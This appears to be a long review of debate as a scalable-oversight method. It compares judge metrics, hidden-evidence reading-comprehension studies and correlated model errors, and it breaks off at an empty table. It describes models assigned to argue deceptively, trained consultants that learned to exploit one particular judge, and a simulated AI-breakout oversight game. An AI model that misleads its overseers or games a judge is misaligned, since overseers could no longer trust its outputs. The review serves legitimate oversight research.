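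Accuracy is the easiest measure to understand, but a judge who approved everything would still score 0.737 here. That judge's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers approved, would be 1. Reports of false positives need to state the denominator, because debate cut them by 28 percentage points as a share of wrong answers but by only 7.5 points as a share of all verdicts. The reduction of 7 to 10 points that Elasky and colleagues report for their successful pairings appears to be a share of all verdicts, which would understate the share of wrong answers that the critic helped the judge reject.

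Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong answers, so both groups count equally regardless of size. Youden's J, which equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, gives the same information on a different scale. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 on average for a judge who guesses at random, no matter how often that judge labels an answer "correct".

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend these two measures for choosing judges that compare models. If a share x of a model's answers is right, the judge will approve a share

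y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x),

where TPR is the share of right answers it approves and FPR the false positive rate. When x rises by some amount, y therefore rises by J times that amount. If a model improved by 10 points, its approval rate would rise by 6.2 points under the debate judge and by 3.4 under the consultancy judge. This assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, which may not hold in training.

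Macro-F1 averages two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. The F1 score for right answers is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of right answers that the judge approves, and precision, the share of approved answers that are right. It is low if either is low. The Matthews correlation coefficient measures the correlation between verdicts and true labels, from −1 to 1. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* uses it to track whether a judge is getting worse during training, because it draws on all four counts (right and wrong answers, each approved or rejected) and class imbalance affects it less than it affects accuracy.

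Macro-F1 and the Matthews coefficient still depend on how many answers are right, which affects comparisons between easy and hard tasks. Suppose the debate judge keeps the same error rates but the proposer is right 95% of the time. Accuracy rises from 0.88 to 0.94, while macro-F1 falls from 0.83 to 0.75 and the Matthews coefficient falls from 0.67 to 0.51. Youden's J and balanced accuracy don't change. Someone who looked only at macro-F1 could conclude that the judge does worse on easy tasks, even though its error rates are the same.

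### Does macro-F1 favour debate?

Julian Michael, one of the three researchers who compared trained debaters with trained consultants, commented on the results of Elasky and colleagues and objected to the use of macro-F1. Consultancy makes judges say "correct" more often than debate does. Macro-F1 gives a higher score to a judge whose verdicts are more evenly split, so debate might score better for that reason alone.

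Michael gave the example of two judges who guess at random, one saying "correct" half the time and the other 90% of the time. He put their macro-F1 scores at 0.5 and 0.18. If half the answers they judge are right, the formula gives 0.50 and about 0.40. The gap is smaller than Michael suggested, but the scores still differ even though neither judge knows anything about the answers.

Elasky and colleagues replied that accuracy has the opposite bias. If 60.8% of answers are right, a judge who always agrees has an accuracy of 60.8%, which looks respectable, and a macro-F1 of 0.378. They also calculated how much of debate's advantage could come from the effect Michael described. For a judge who says "correct" with probability p regardless of the answer, when a share π of answers is right,

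chance macro-F1 = ½ [2πp/(π + p) + 2(1 − π)(1 − p)/((1 − π) + (1 − p))].

In the programming experiment π was 0.737. The judge said "correct" 79.0% of the time after debate and 86.4% of the time after consultancy.

- Debate: ½ (0.763 + 0.234) = 0.498
- Consultancy: ½ (0.795 + 0.179) = 0.487

Guessing at these rates would give debate an advantage of about one point, whereas the actual advantage was 14 points.

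This calculation is reassuring but covers only judges who guess, and the judges here did much better than guessing. The confusion table gives more direct evidence. The judge approved 72 fewer answers after debate than after consultancy. If it had simply become stricter and rejected 72 of its approved answers at random, about 58 of them would have been right, and macro-F1 would have dropped to 0.66. Instead, it approved 73 fewer wrong answers and one more right answer. Youden's J also supports the conclusion that debate helped, and Elasky and colleagues found a significant improvement in it in all five of the experiments where they say debate helped.

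Michael's concern still matters for the size of the effect. When the same Qwen models debated mathematics problems, debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points on macro-F1, 6.3 on balanced accuracy and only 2.5 on plain accuracy. All three figures come from the same verdicts, so a reader who saw only the macro-F1 gain would overestimate how many verdicts had improved.

Michael's second objection was that, with a critic who may agree, the set-up resembled a grader with extra steps more than an adversarial debate. Choosing a different score cannot resolve this objection. The results show whether an independent critic helps the judge, but they provide much less evidence about debaters who are trying to win.

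### Performance gap recovered

In training experiments, researchers often care more about whether the proposer improves than about the judge's verdicts. They can express debate's gain as a share of the largest gain they could have hoped for:

performance gap recovered = (debate − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline).

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the baseline is 72.63%, the proposer's peak accuracy when it trains on a judge's verdicts without a critic. The ceiling is 77.30%, from training on the true answers. With debate, peak accuracy was 74.74%, so debate recovered 2.11 of the 4.67 points between the baseline and the ceiling, or 45%.

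The measure makes it easier to compare tasks with different amounts of room for improvement. But it makes a modest gain of two points look impressive, and when the gap is small, slight changes in the accuracies can change the percentage a lot. The ceiling came from a single training run, and the lower end of its 95% interval is 75.85%. With that as the ceiling, debate would have recovered 66% of the gap. With the lower end of debate's own interval, 73.69%, it would have recovered only 23%. It is best to report the accuracies next to the percentage.

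### Does the protocol reward truth over deception?

Sudhir and colleagues argue that verdict accuracy is the wrong measure if the aim is to train honest models. What matters for training is whether a model does better by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. Their agent score difference measures this:

ASD = log p⊤ − log p⊥.

The experimenters run the protocol twice. In one run, the model argues for the true answer, and p⊤ is the probability the judge then assigns to that answer. In the other, the model argues for the false answer, and p⊥ is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer. If p⊤ is 0.8 and p⊥ is 0.6, the difference in log probability is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29.

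OpenTrust gets a score of zero, because the judge believes the model completely whether or not it is honest, so honesty gives the model no advantage. The experimenters also don't have to decide how often a consultant lies, which resolves the dispute between open and assigned consultancy. In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the judge reads the same transcript in both cases, so p⊥ = 1 − p⊤ and the measure is equivalent to scoring the judge.

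They tried the measure on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as judge and stronger models from Anthropic and DeepSeek arguing. They replaced the logarithms with squared errors to avoid infinite values, which simplifies the measure to 2 × (p⊤ − p⊥), with a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, direct answering 1.24 and consultancy only 0.28 to 0.37. In the simultaneous debates, the judge therefore gave the true answer an average probability of about 0.85, compared with 0.81 on its own. Debate improved only modestly on direct answering, and its much larger lead over consultancy is mostly due to consultancy's poor performance.

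A version in which the judge heard one side but couldn't ask questions scored 1.23, far above consultancy. Sudhir and colleagues conclude that asking questions made the judge easier to manipulate. That is plausible, but the consultants also had a different prompt, which told them that their only goal was to convince the judge.

The main weakness of the agent score difference is that it relies on models that lie on request. A model with its own reasons to deceive might lie more skilfully. The score difference is also an average, so a protocol could score well by rewarding honesty on most questions even if it strongly rewarded a few dangerous lies. Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases as well.

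### Measuring judges and debaters as they become more capable

A result for one pair of models may not hold for the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight changes with capability by using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. They call the overseer the Guard and the system it oversees the Houdini. The Guard's chance of winning is

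p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

where E_G and E_H are the two ratings. A player 400 points ahead has odds of ten to one.

Engels and colleagues give every model one rating as Guard and another as Houdini in each of four games, including debate. They plot these ratings against the model's general capability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They expect a line that is flat while a model is too weak to play, then rises, and flattens once the model can't play any better.

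In the debate game, two models argued for assigned, opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge couldn't see any source article. The game used 20 questions from each of four datasets. Judges' ratings rose with their capability, while debaters' ratings stayed roughly constant. If this pattern holds, it is good news, because it suggests that judges benefit more from general progress than persuaders do. But a more capable judge also knows more answers before the debate begins, so its higher rating doesn't show that the arguments helped.

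Engels and colleagues also use their fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points more capable in general, if intermediate models oversee each other in a chain where this helps. Debate has the highest success rate of the four games, at 51.7%, and a simulated AI breakout has the lowest, at 9.4%. This ranking is misleading because debate's rate is less than two points above chance. As Engels and colleagues note, a debate judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The estimates are also extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest models they used were only 274 points apart.

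### A procedure for comparing protocols

The following steps avoid most of these problems.

1. **Sort the questions by difficulty before looking at the verdicts.** Solve rates should come from separate attempts. If the experimenters use the answers under debate, the "easy" questions will partly be those on which the proposer was lucky. They should also record how often the critic finds a real flaw and how often the judge can check it. Balanced accuracy or Youden's J is safer than macro-F1 for comparing the resulting groups.

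2. **Use the same questions and the same initial answers for every protocol.** A hard question then affects both sides of the comparison. Elasky and colleagues did this and analysed the results with a paired bootstrap. A computer draws a new sample of questions from the original ones, allowing repeats, scores both protocols on it and subtracts. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the differences gives the confidence interval.

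3. **Report both kinds of error, with the counts.** The number of wrong answers limits how well one can estimate the false positive rate. With 257 wrong answers and a rate of 33%, the margin of error is about six points either way. An easy group of 200 questions might contain only ten wrong answers, which makes it about 29 points. Both error rates are also necessary for correcting a judge's scores, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* explains. The debate judge above approved 79.0% of answers when only 73.7% were right.

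4. **Test the difference between protocols directly.** If debate significantly beats direct answering and consultancy doesn't, debate may still be no better than consultancy. In the same way, a claim that debate helps more on hard questions needs a test of whether the two gains differ. Several comparisons also raise the risk of a lucky result. Holm's method deals with this by requiring stronger evidence from the most significant results: with five comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.01, the next below 0.0125, and so on. The gains that Elasky and colleagues found in three of their five main comparisons pass this test.

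5. **State the smallest effect the experiment could have detected.** For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, this is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. In the two pairings where Elasky and colleagues found no benefit, it was 3.3 and 4.6 points of macro-F1, so they read the results as ruling out larger gains and not as proof of zero effect. Their Gemini experiment had only 120 puzzles and a confidence interval from 6 to 23 points. By the same calculation it could reliably detect only gains of about 12 points or more, so an experiment of that size would usually miss a true gain of five.

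## Does debate help mainly when the judge cannot see the evidence?

In studies up to 2024, debate improved verdicts fairly reliably when the debaters could read something the judge couldn't (a hidden-evidence setting), and only occasionally when everyone saw the same material (a visible-evidence setting). Much of the evidence comes from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Experimenters usually chose its harder questions, which most people get wrong after skimming the text for 45 seconds but get right with time to read it. They also cut the four options to two, the right answer and a tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

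### Judges who could skim the story

The earliest of these experiments used people in every role. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories. For each answer option, a writer wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and picked one to three short quotations to support it. 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose an answer. All of them could scroll through the story. Some also saw the quotations, and others saw both the quotations and the arguments.

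Quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. On about half of the questions, those with the most tempting wrong options, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions.

One possible reason was that neither writer had responded to the other's argument, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added written rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They kept the 16 best judges from a pilot group of 32 and gave them up to five minutes per verdict. These judges were right 74.8% of the time with just the story and quotations, 72.8% with the opening arguments as well, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. None of these differences was statistically significant. Poor writing doesn't seem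 to explain the result, because two raters gave a sample of the arguments an average score above seven out of ten.

### Judges who could not read the story at all

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let the judge read the story. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and lost a few points for each extra round.

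Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 assigned consultancies (p = 0.04). No judges answered without help, but in 91% of debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so answering without help would have been close to guessing. The comparison with consultancy is less reliable because Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy about four months after the debates began, and the group of participants changed over that time.

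When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, human judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. When it did so as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 60% for human consultants. It also argued badly in debates, where 35% of the text it quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for people.

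A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported much better results from model debaters. The study used GPT-4 Turbo with best-of-16 sampling, in which the debater writes 16 versions of each argument and a scoring model picks the most persuasive one. Debates lasted three rounds, and a program checked every quotation against the story.

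| Judge | Direct answering | Assigned consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The human debate and consultancy figures come from 21 judges, 47 questions and 953 verdicts. The 60% figure comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain is approximate. GPT-4 Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story itself, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between its accuracy without the story and its accuracy with it.

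The model judge's 54% accuracy with consultancy is a poor baseline because the judge sided with the consultant about 90% of the time, as Julian Michael pointed out in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Most of debate's 22-point lead over consultancy may therefore come from this judge's tendency to side with the consultant. Debate's 10-point lead with human judges is more informative.

### Stronger debaters

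Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of sampling and revision. Debaters with higher win rates led the judge to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. If the pattern for debaters held in general, developers could expect more accurate verdicts from training models to win debates, even without knowing the true answers.

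An earlier attempt to find this pattern failed. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 to write one argument each, without seeing the other side's, for a judge who couldn't read the story. On 500 new questions, judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while the accuracy of a judge who saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. But the improvement seems to have come from training the judge, since each figure averages over debaters of different strengths. Accuracy didn't clearly rise with the debaters' strength.

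*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports a small gain in judge accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, by having it debate copies of itself and reinforcing the speeches that the judge found more convincing. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned to give realistic probabilities. Over the final round of training, the debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. On 433 test questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the initial one (p < 10⁻⁶).

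The researchers also trained consultants. Training raised the rate at which they convinced the judge from 36% to about 50%, but the judge's accuracy didn't improve. The consultants also seem to have learned what worked on that particular judge. Their win rates under it had a correlation of only 0.51 with their win rates under a second judge, GPT-4o, compared with 0.98 for the debaters.

### Why the first studies found nothing

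Michael and colleagues suggested that their debates worked better partly because they had no fixed length, since a debater who may always face another reply has more reason not to lie. This may be true of skilled human debaters, but later experiments with models don't support it. Khan and colleagues got the best accuracy from model judges after one or two rounds, and weaker judges became less accurate with more rounds. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and Arnesen and colleagues found one-round debates as useful as two-round ones.

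Genuine quotations can't explain the difference either, because the writers in the 2022 study also quoted directly from the story. The debaters' skill may have mattered, since Michael and colleagues recruited competitive debaters, but its effect is hard to separate from those of the other changes.

The judge's access to the story is a better explanation. Parrish and colleagues let their judges search the story, and a judge who can find the relevant passage has less need for debaters to describe it.

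The studies also measured different things. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who had quotations and arguments with judges who had quotations alone, which isolates the effect of the arguments. Khan and colleagues compared judges who had both with judges who had neither. If Parrish and colleagues had used the story alone as their baseline, they too would have seen a gain, from 68.0% to 71.7% on the questions above. So the results conflict less than one would expect from the papers' titles. In both studies, the judges may have benefited mainly from the quotations.

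### Does debate do more than find quotations?

Khan and colleagues compared debates in which the debaters could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The model judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made its verdicts less accurate, because the dishonest debater could use them to explain away the evidence. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

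Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three versions of consultancy to separate the value of hearing both sides from the value of letting them reply to each other.

| What the judge receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case for an assigned answer | 68% |
| A case for each answer, read and scored separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| A case for each answer, read together | 75% |
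| A debate, in which each side can also reply to the other | 77% |

Seven of the nine points separating debate from consultancy appear even when neither side has seen the other's case. Replies account for at most two points, and some of that may instead reflect differences in how debaters and consultants were trained. Debaters also quoted nearly twice as many words after training as before. In these experiments, winning debates seems to have depended more on presenting evidence than on refuting the opponent.

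But judges don't always do better when they see more of the evidence. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and the debaters together only 3.5%, yet judges did better with debate. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and leave out the one passage that would settle the question. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get such evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote the missing passage. This benefit is largest when the judge can't look for the passage themselves.

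However, opponents don't always find the important evidence. In the same study, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong. Khan and colleagues traced 67% of their human judges' errors in debates to the honest debater choosing poor quotations.

*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* complicates this account with an experiment on a different kind of hidden knowledge. A judge model with 70 billion parameters knew nothing about the subject and couldn't check any facts, but its verdicts were almost perfect. When judges could check a limited number of facts, their error rate rose by up to 7.5 percentage points. So a judge may be able to learn from arguments without verified evidence, and limited access to the evidence can lead to more errors than no access.

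### The same protocols with and without hidden text

Kenton and colleagues compared both settings directly, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, only the debaters could read the article that contained the answer. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Five of these covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and the sixth used questions with images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated in all nine tasks, before judges of different strengths.

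Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task. The comparison with direct answering was less favourable.

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, article hidden | Debate against direct answering, text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

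The last row gives the clearest evidence for the hidden-evidence explanation. This judge was the same model as the debaters, so its only disadvantage in the article tasks was that it couldn't read the article. Debate helped it on those tasks but harmed it on tasks where nothing was hidden, so its gain must have come mostly from information in the article that the debaters passed on. Every judge, including the weakest, did even better when it could read the article itself.

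Testing a judge as capable as the debaters doesn't show whether debate helps a less capable judge. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are better tests of that, and debate helped them little or not at all on tasks where they could see the evidence. Because Kenton and colleagues tested four judges, the one significant gain is weak evidence that debate helps. Debate made no significant difference on the image questions, where only Gemini 1.5 Pro could serve as judge.

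Stronger debaters also led to more accurate verdicts when the article was hidden from the judge, but this trend was much less clear when the judge could see the evidence. A small replication on 100 school mathematics problems had similar results. Each problem came with a generated wrong answer and a false proof of it, and seven debater models were tested with four judges. Debate beat consultancy only slightly, didn't consistently beat direct answering, and didn't become more useful as the debaters became more persuasive.

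Khan and colleagues had the same problem before they settled on hidden stories. On nine of ten benchmarks where the judge could see the evidence, GPT-4 did worse when judging debates between copies of itself than with the best single-model method. Debates between copies of GPT-4 also did not help Claude 2 on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The hidden-story experiments therefore tested debate in a setting that the researchers chose partly because debate worked there.

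Kenton and colleagues found one benefit of debate that didn't depend on hidden text. When a debater or consultant defended the answer it would have given itself, judges rejected wrong answers much more often after a debate than after a consultancy, but they also accepted right answers somewhat less often. On the visible text tasks the model chose the right answer 84% of the time, so a loss of one point on right answers cancelled a gain of about five points on wrong ones. Overall, the strongest judge was about as accurate with debate as with open consultancy, and the weaker judges were less accurate with debate.

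### What a hidden story does and does not imitate

In one story that Parrish and colleagues used, an alien ship has captured some people. The question is what the ship's main concern is. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The story never mentions bounty hunters, so someone who has read it can answer easily, but even an intelligent judge who hasn't read it can only guess.

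The same question can thus be easy for the debaters and practically impossible for the judge. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's solve rate was 92.5% with the story and 48% without it. The model and type of question were the same, so the gap came from access to the evidence rather than ability, though the solve rates alone don't show this. Once a debater quotes the right lines, an ordinary reader can usually see what they mean, so checking an alleged flaw is easy too.

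Hiding the story from the judge imitates some features of supervising a very capable system. Such a system may have far more knowledge than it could explain, and the judge has to rely on what it reveals. The system can also mislead the judge by leaving things out. Michael and colleagues argue that this similarity makes the setting relevant to debates between systems that have much more knowledge than the judge.

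Hiding the evidence from the judge doesn't simulate a gap in reasoning ability between the judge and the debaters. A judge may have every line of a proof or program and still fail to see why one line is wrong. Quoting that line again won't help, and a program can't check an explanation of the error as easily as it can check that a quotation appears in a text. Khan and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to debates in which debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could make up a different story.

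Some knowledge is also hard to quote. If a story has no bounty hunters, an honest debater can't quote a passage to prove it, and can only point out that the opponent has no passage that mentions them. In the human trials by Khan and colleagues, 26% of the wrong debate verdicts involved answers that quotations could not easily support. Michael and colleagues mention expert intuition, which may rest on thousands of examples, too many to present in a short debate.

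### Old models and newer results

Debate's failures on tasks where the judge could see the evidence may be due as much to the limits of 2023 and 2024 models as to debate itself. In the trials by Khan and colleagues, models that had to defend a wrong answer to an exam question often conceded or pointed out their own errors. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the debaters seemed to lack the knowledge to make a persuasive case. Kenton and colleagues suspected another problem, that developers train models to answer questions directly but rarely to judge arguments.

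*GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters* (George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller, 2024) provided some early support for this last explanation. The judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, were trained instead of only prompted. They then benefited from debates between copies of the stronger GPT-4o, although the debaters had no hidden text to quote.

Hidden evidence makes it easier for debate to help a judge, but debate can help without it. Dan Valentine, who worked on the study by Khan and colleagues, called hidden information a good set-up for the models available at the time. He wanted to see GPT-5 debate before a GPT-4 judge with nothing hidden, and said he would think less of debate if it didn't help on tasks where GPT-5 was much better. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues found that debate between newer models could help a weaker judge that could see the whole program.

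## How does the debaters' success rate limit what a judge can learn?

When debaters are nearly always right or nearly always wrong, a judge can do well by giving the same verdict every time, so debate can improve the judge's accuracy only a little. The worked examples use simple probability and invented rates to show how tight this limit is.

### How often exactly one proposer is right

In a two-proposer debate, picking the better answer matters only in split rounds, where one debater is right and the other is wrong. Let each proposer be right with probability p, and let r be the correlation between their successes. It is 0 if one proposer's result is no help in predicting the other's, and 1 if they always succeed and fail together. Then

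both right = p² + r × p(1 − p)

both wrong = (1 − p)² + r × p(1 − p)

split = 2p(1 − p)(1 − r).

| Each proposer's accuracy (p) | Correlation (r) | Split | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0 | 26.9% | 70.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.84 | 0.8 | 5.4% | 81.3% | 13.3% |
| 0.46 | 0 | 49.7% | 21.2% | 29.2% |
| 0.46 | 0.8 | 9.9% | 41.0% | 49.0% |

The harder task produces nearly twice as many split rounds at either correlation. But raising r from 0 to 0.8 removes four fifths of the split rounds at any difficulty, because the factor (1 − r) doesn't depend on p. Half of the lost split rounds become both-wrong rounds, so on the easier task both-wrong rounds rise from 2.6% to 13.3% of all rounds.

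A judge who always picks the right answer when either proposer offers it will still be wrong whenever both proposers are wrong. On the easier task, this judge would be right 97.4% of the time if the correlation between the proposers, r, is 0, and 86.7% if r is 0.8, compared with 84% from relying on one proposer. On the harder task, the figures are 70.8% and 51.0%, compared with 46%. So when r is 0.8, choosing perfectly between the proposers gains only 3 to 5 percentage points over relying on one.

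A correlation of 0.8 is realistic for copies of one model. In the February 2026 experiments by Elasky and Nakasako, GPT-5-mini was right about 84% of the time on programming tasks and 44% to 48% of the time on grid puzzles. Both proposers were right in 82% of the programming rounds and 44% of the puzzle rounds. The formulas above then give an r of roughly 0.85 to 0.9, with only about 4% of rounds split on each benchmark. These estimates are rough because they depend on small differences between rounded figures, and the share of split puzzle rounds could be as high as 8%.

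Two copies can have correlated results even if they work independently, because some questions are harder than others. If a model solves a question with probability q, and q varies between questions, then two independent attempts have

r = variance of q / [p(1 − p)],

where p is the average of q. Suppose a model solves half of a benchmark. If it has a 50% chance on every question, r is 0 and half the rounds are split. If it always solves one half of the questions and never solves the other, r is 1 and no round is split. A middling average solve rate therefore doesn't guarantee disagreement. The benchmark also needs individual questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

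### How similar are models' mistakes?

Using two different models should help only if they fail on different questions. Raw agreement is a poor test of this, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) starts from error consistency, which corrects for chance agreement and equals r when the two models are equally accurate. The paper's own measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option. By that measure, models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

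*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did accurate models that shared neither. Some of this agreement probably reflects tempting wrong options rather than any special similarity between the models, but the difficulty for a judge is the same either way.

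*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found similar results when it tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. The models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Correlated errors are one possible reason the vote did poorly. Another is that weaker models' votes counted equally. With 15 models, some of the right answers were also probably lucky guesses.

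These studies measure how often two wrong models give the same answer, which is different from r, the tendency to fail on the same questions. Tieman and Markou (2026) separate the two in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They multiply the probability that both models are wrong, given that at least one is, by the probability that they then give the same wrong answer. In the illustration with p = 0.84, the first probability rises from 9% to 71% as r goes from 0 to 0.8.

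The second probability matters because two different wrong answers at least warn the judge that something may be amiss. If a puzzle has only one solution, both answers can't be right. Two identical wrong answers give no such warning. (For programs the warning is weaker, since two very different programs can both be correct.)

Tieman and Markou also tested whether developers could choose models that fail differently. They used a data-compression program to estimate how much 38 models' responses to open-ended prompts differed, then formed groups of five with the most varied responses. Majority votes of these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups, a reduction of about a tenth. Tieman and Markou suggest that the gain is modest partly because current models differ little, even across 20 providers.

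### Debaters copied from one model

*Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) gives an example of copies of a model making the same mistakes. Three runs of a Gemini model answered questions about videos. Their majority vote scored 77.4%, compared with 78.5% for an ordinary single call. When the model was wrong, two or more runs often shared the same misreading, such as counting one person twice across two shots, so the vote confirmed the error.

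But copies of a model don't always fail on the same problems. Nitarach (2026, *Model Capability Dominates*) tested gpt-oss-120B on 50 very hard competition problems, and it was right on about 69% of single attempts. If it had succeeded on the same problems every time, it would have solved only about 35 of them, however many times it tried. With 20 attempts per problem, it found the right answer at least once on about 45. Its wrong answers on these problems were also scattered over many values, which makes them easier to notice.

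Telling the copies to work differently didn't help. Nitarach assigned other strategies, such as trying small cases or working backwards, to some of the eight attempts at each problem. By majority vote, the mixed groups solved 38 to 40 problems, compared with an average of 39.3 for groups with identical instructions, a difference within the normal variation between runs. The alternative strategies tended to be weaker, so any gain in variety came with a loss of accuracy.

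When copies do disagree, a judge can use the disagreement. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, had a model compare agents' reasoning at the points where it diverged. When most agents were wrong but at least one was right, the model recovered the right answer in 65% of cases on school mathematics and 82% on competition mathematics. A majority vote fails in all of these cases by definition. The agents were small models, so these rates may not carry over to stronger ones. The method also needs at least one agent to get the answer right.

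A judge can share the debaters' mistakes too. Goel and colleagues found that model judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. In the proposer-critic experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the judge always came from the same family as the debaters. When a reader suggested that a critic and judge from one family might miss the same errors, Elasky and colleagues thought this was likely and planned to test pairings across families.

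### What one proposer leaves to gain

In a debate with one proposer, the judge accepts or rejects a single answer. Let a be the share of answers that are right. A judge who always gives the commoner verdict, without looking at anything, will be right either a or 1 − a of the time, whichever is larger. The headroom above this is

min(a, 1 − a).

Without a debate, a judge can do no better than always accept or always reject the proposer's answer, whichever is right more often. If the proposer is right 84% of the time, a debate can improve on that accuracy by at most 16 percentage points. The limit is 46 points if the proposer is right 46% of the time, and 6 points if the proposer is right 6% of the time. It is highest, at 50 points, when half the answers are right.

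The real headroom is usually smaller than the debaters' error rate, because most judges can already tell some right answers from wrong ones. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a judge that accepted every program gpt-oss-120B wrote would have been wrong about 32% of the time. The smaller gpt-oss-20B, judging the programs without any arguments, was wrong only 17% of the time, which left the critic about half of the headroom. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 was wrong on 37% of Opus 4.6's puzzle answers, hardly better than the 39.5% error rate from accepting them all.

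### One critic on easier and harder tasks

The judge now has a critic that objects to 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The judge rejects an answer if the critic objects and accepts it otherwise.

On the easier task, 840 of 1,000 answers are right. The critic objects to 128 of the 160 wrong answers and 84 of the right ones. The judge correctly rejects those 128 wrong answers and accepts the 756 right ones the critic didn't object to, for an accuracy of 88.4%, only 4.4 points better than accepting everything. On the harder task, 460 of 1,000 answers are right. The critic objects to 432 of the 540 wrong answers and 46 of the right ones, and the judge's accuracy is 84.6%. Rejecting everything would have scored 54%, so the same critic adds 30.6 points.

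The critic's objections are also less likely to be correct on the easier task. By Bayes' rule, an objection raises the probability that the answer is wrong from 16% to 60% on the easier task and from 54% to 90% on the harder one. Two in five objections on the easier task are false alarms because most of the answers are right.

On very hard tasks, the critic may struggle too. Suppose only 6% of answers are right, and the critic objects to 40% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones.

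| | 84% of answers right | 46% of answers right | 6% right, weaker critic |
|---|---|---|---|
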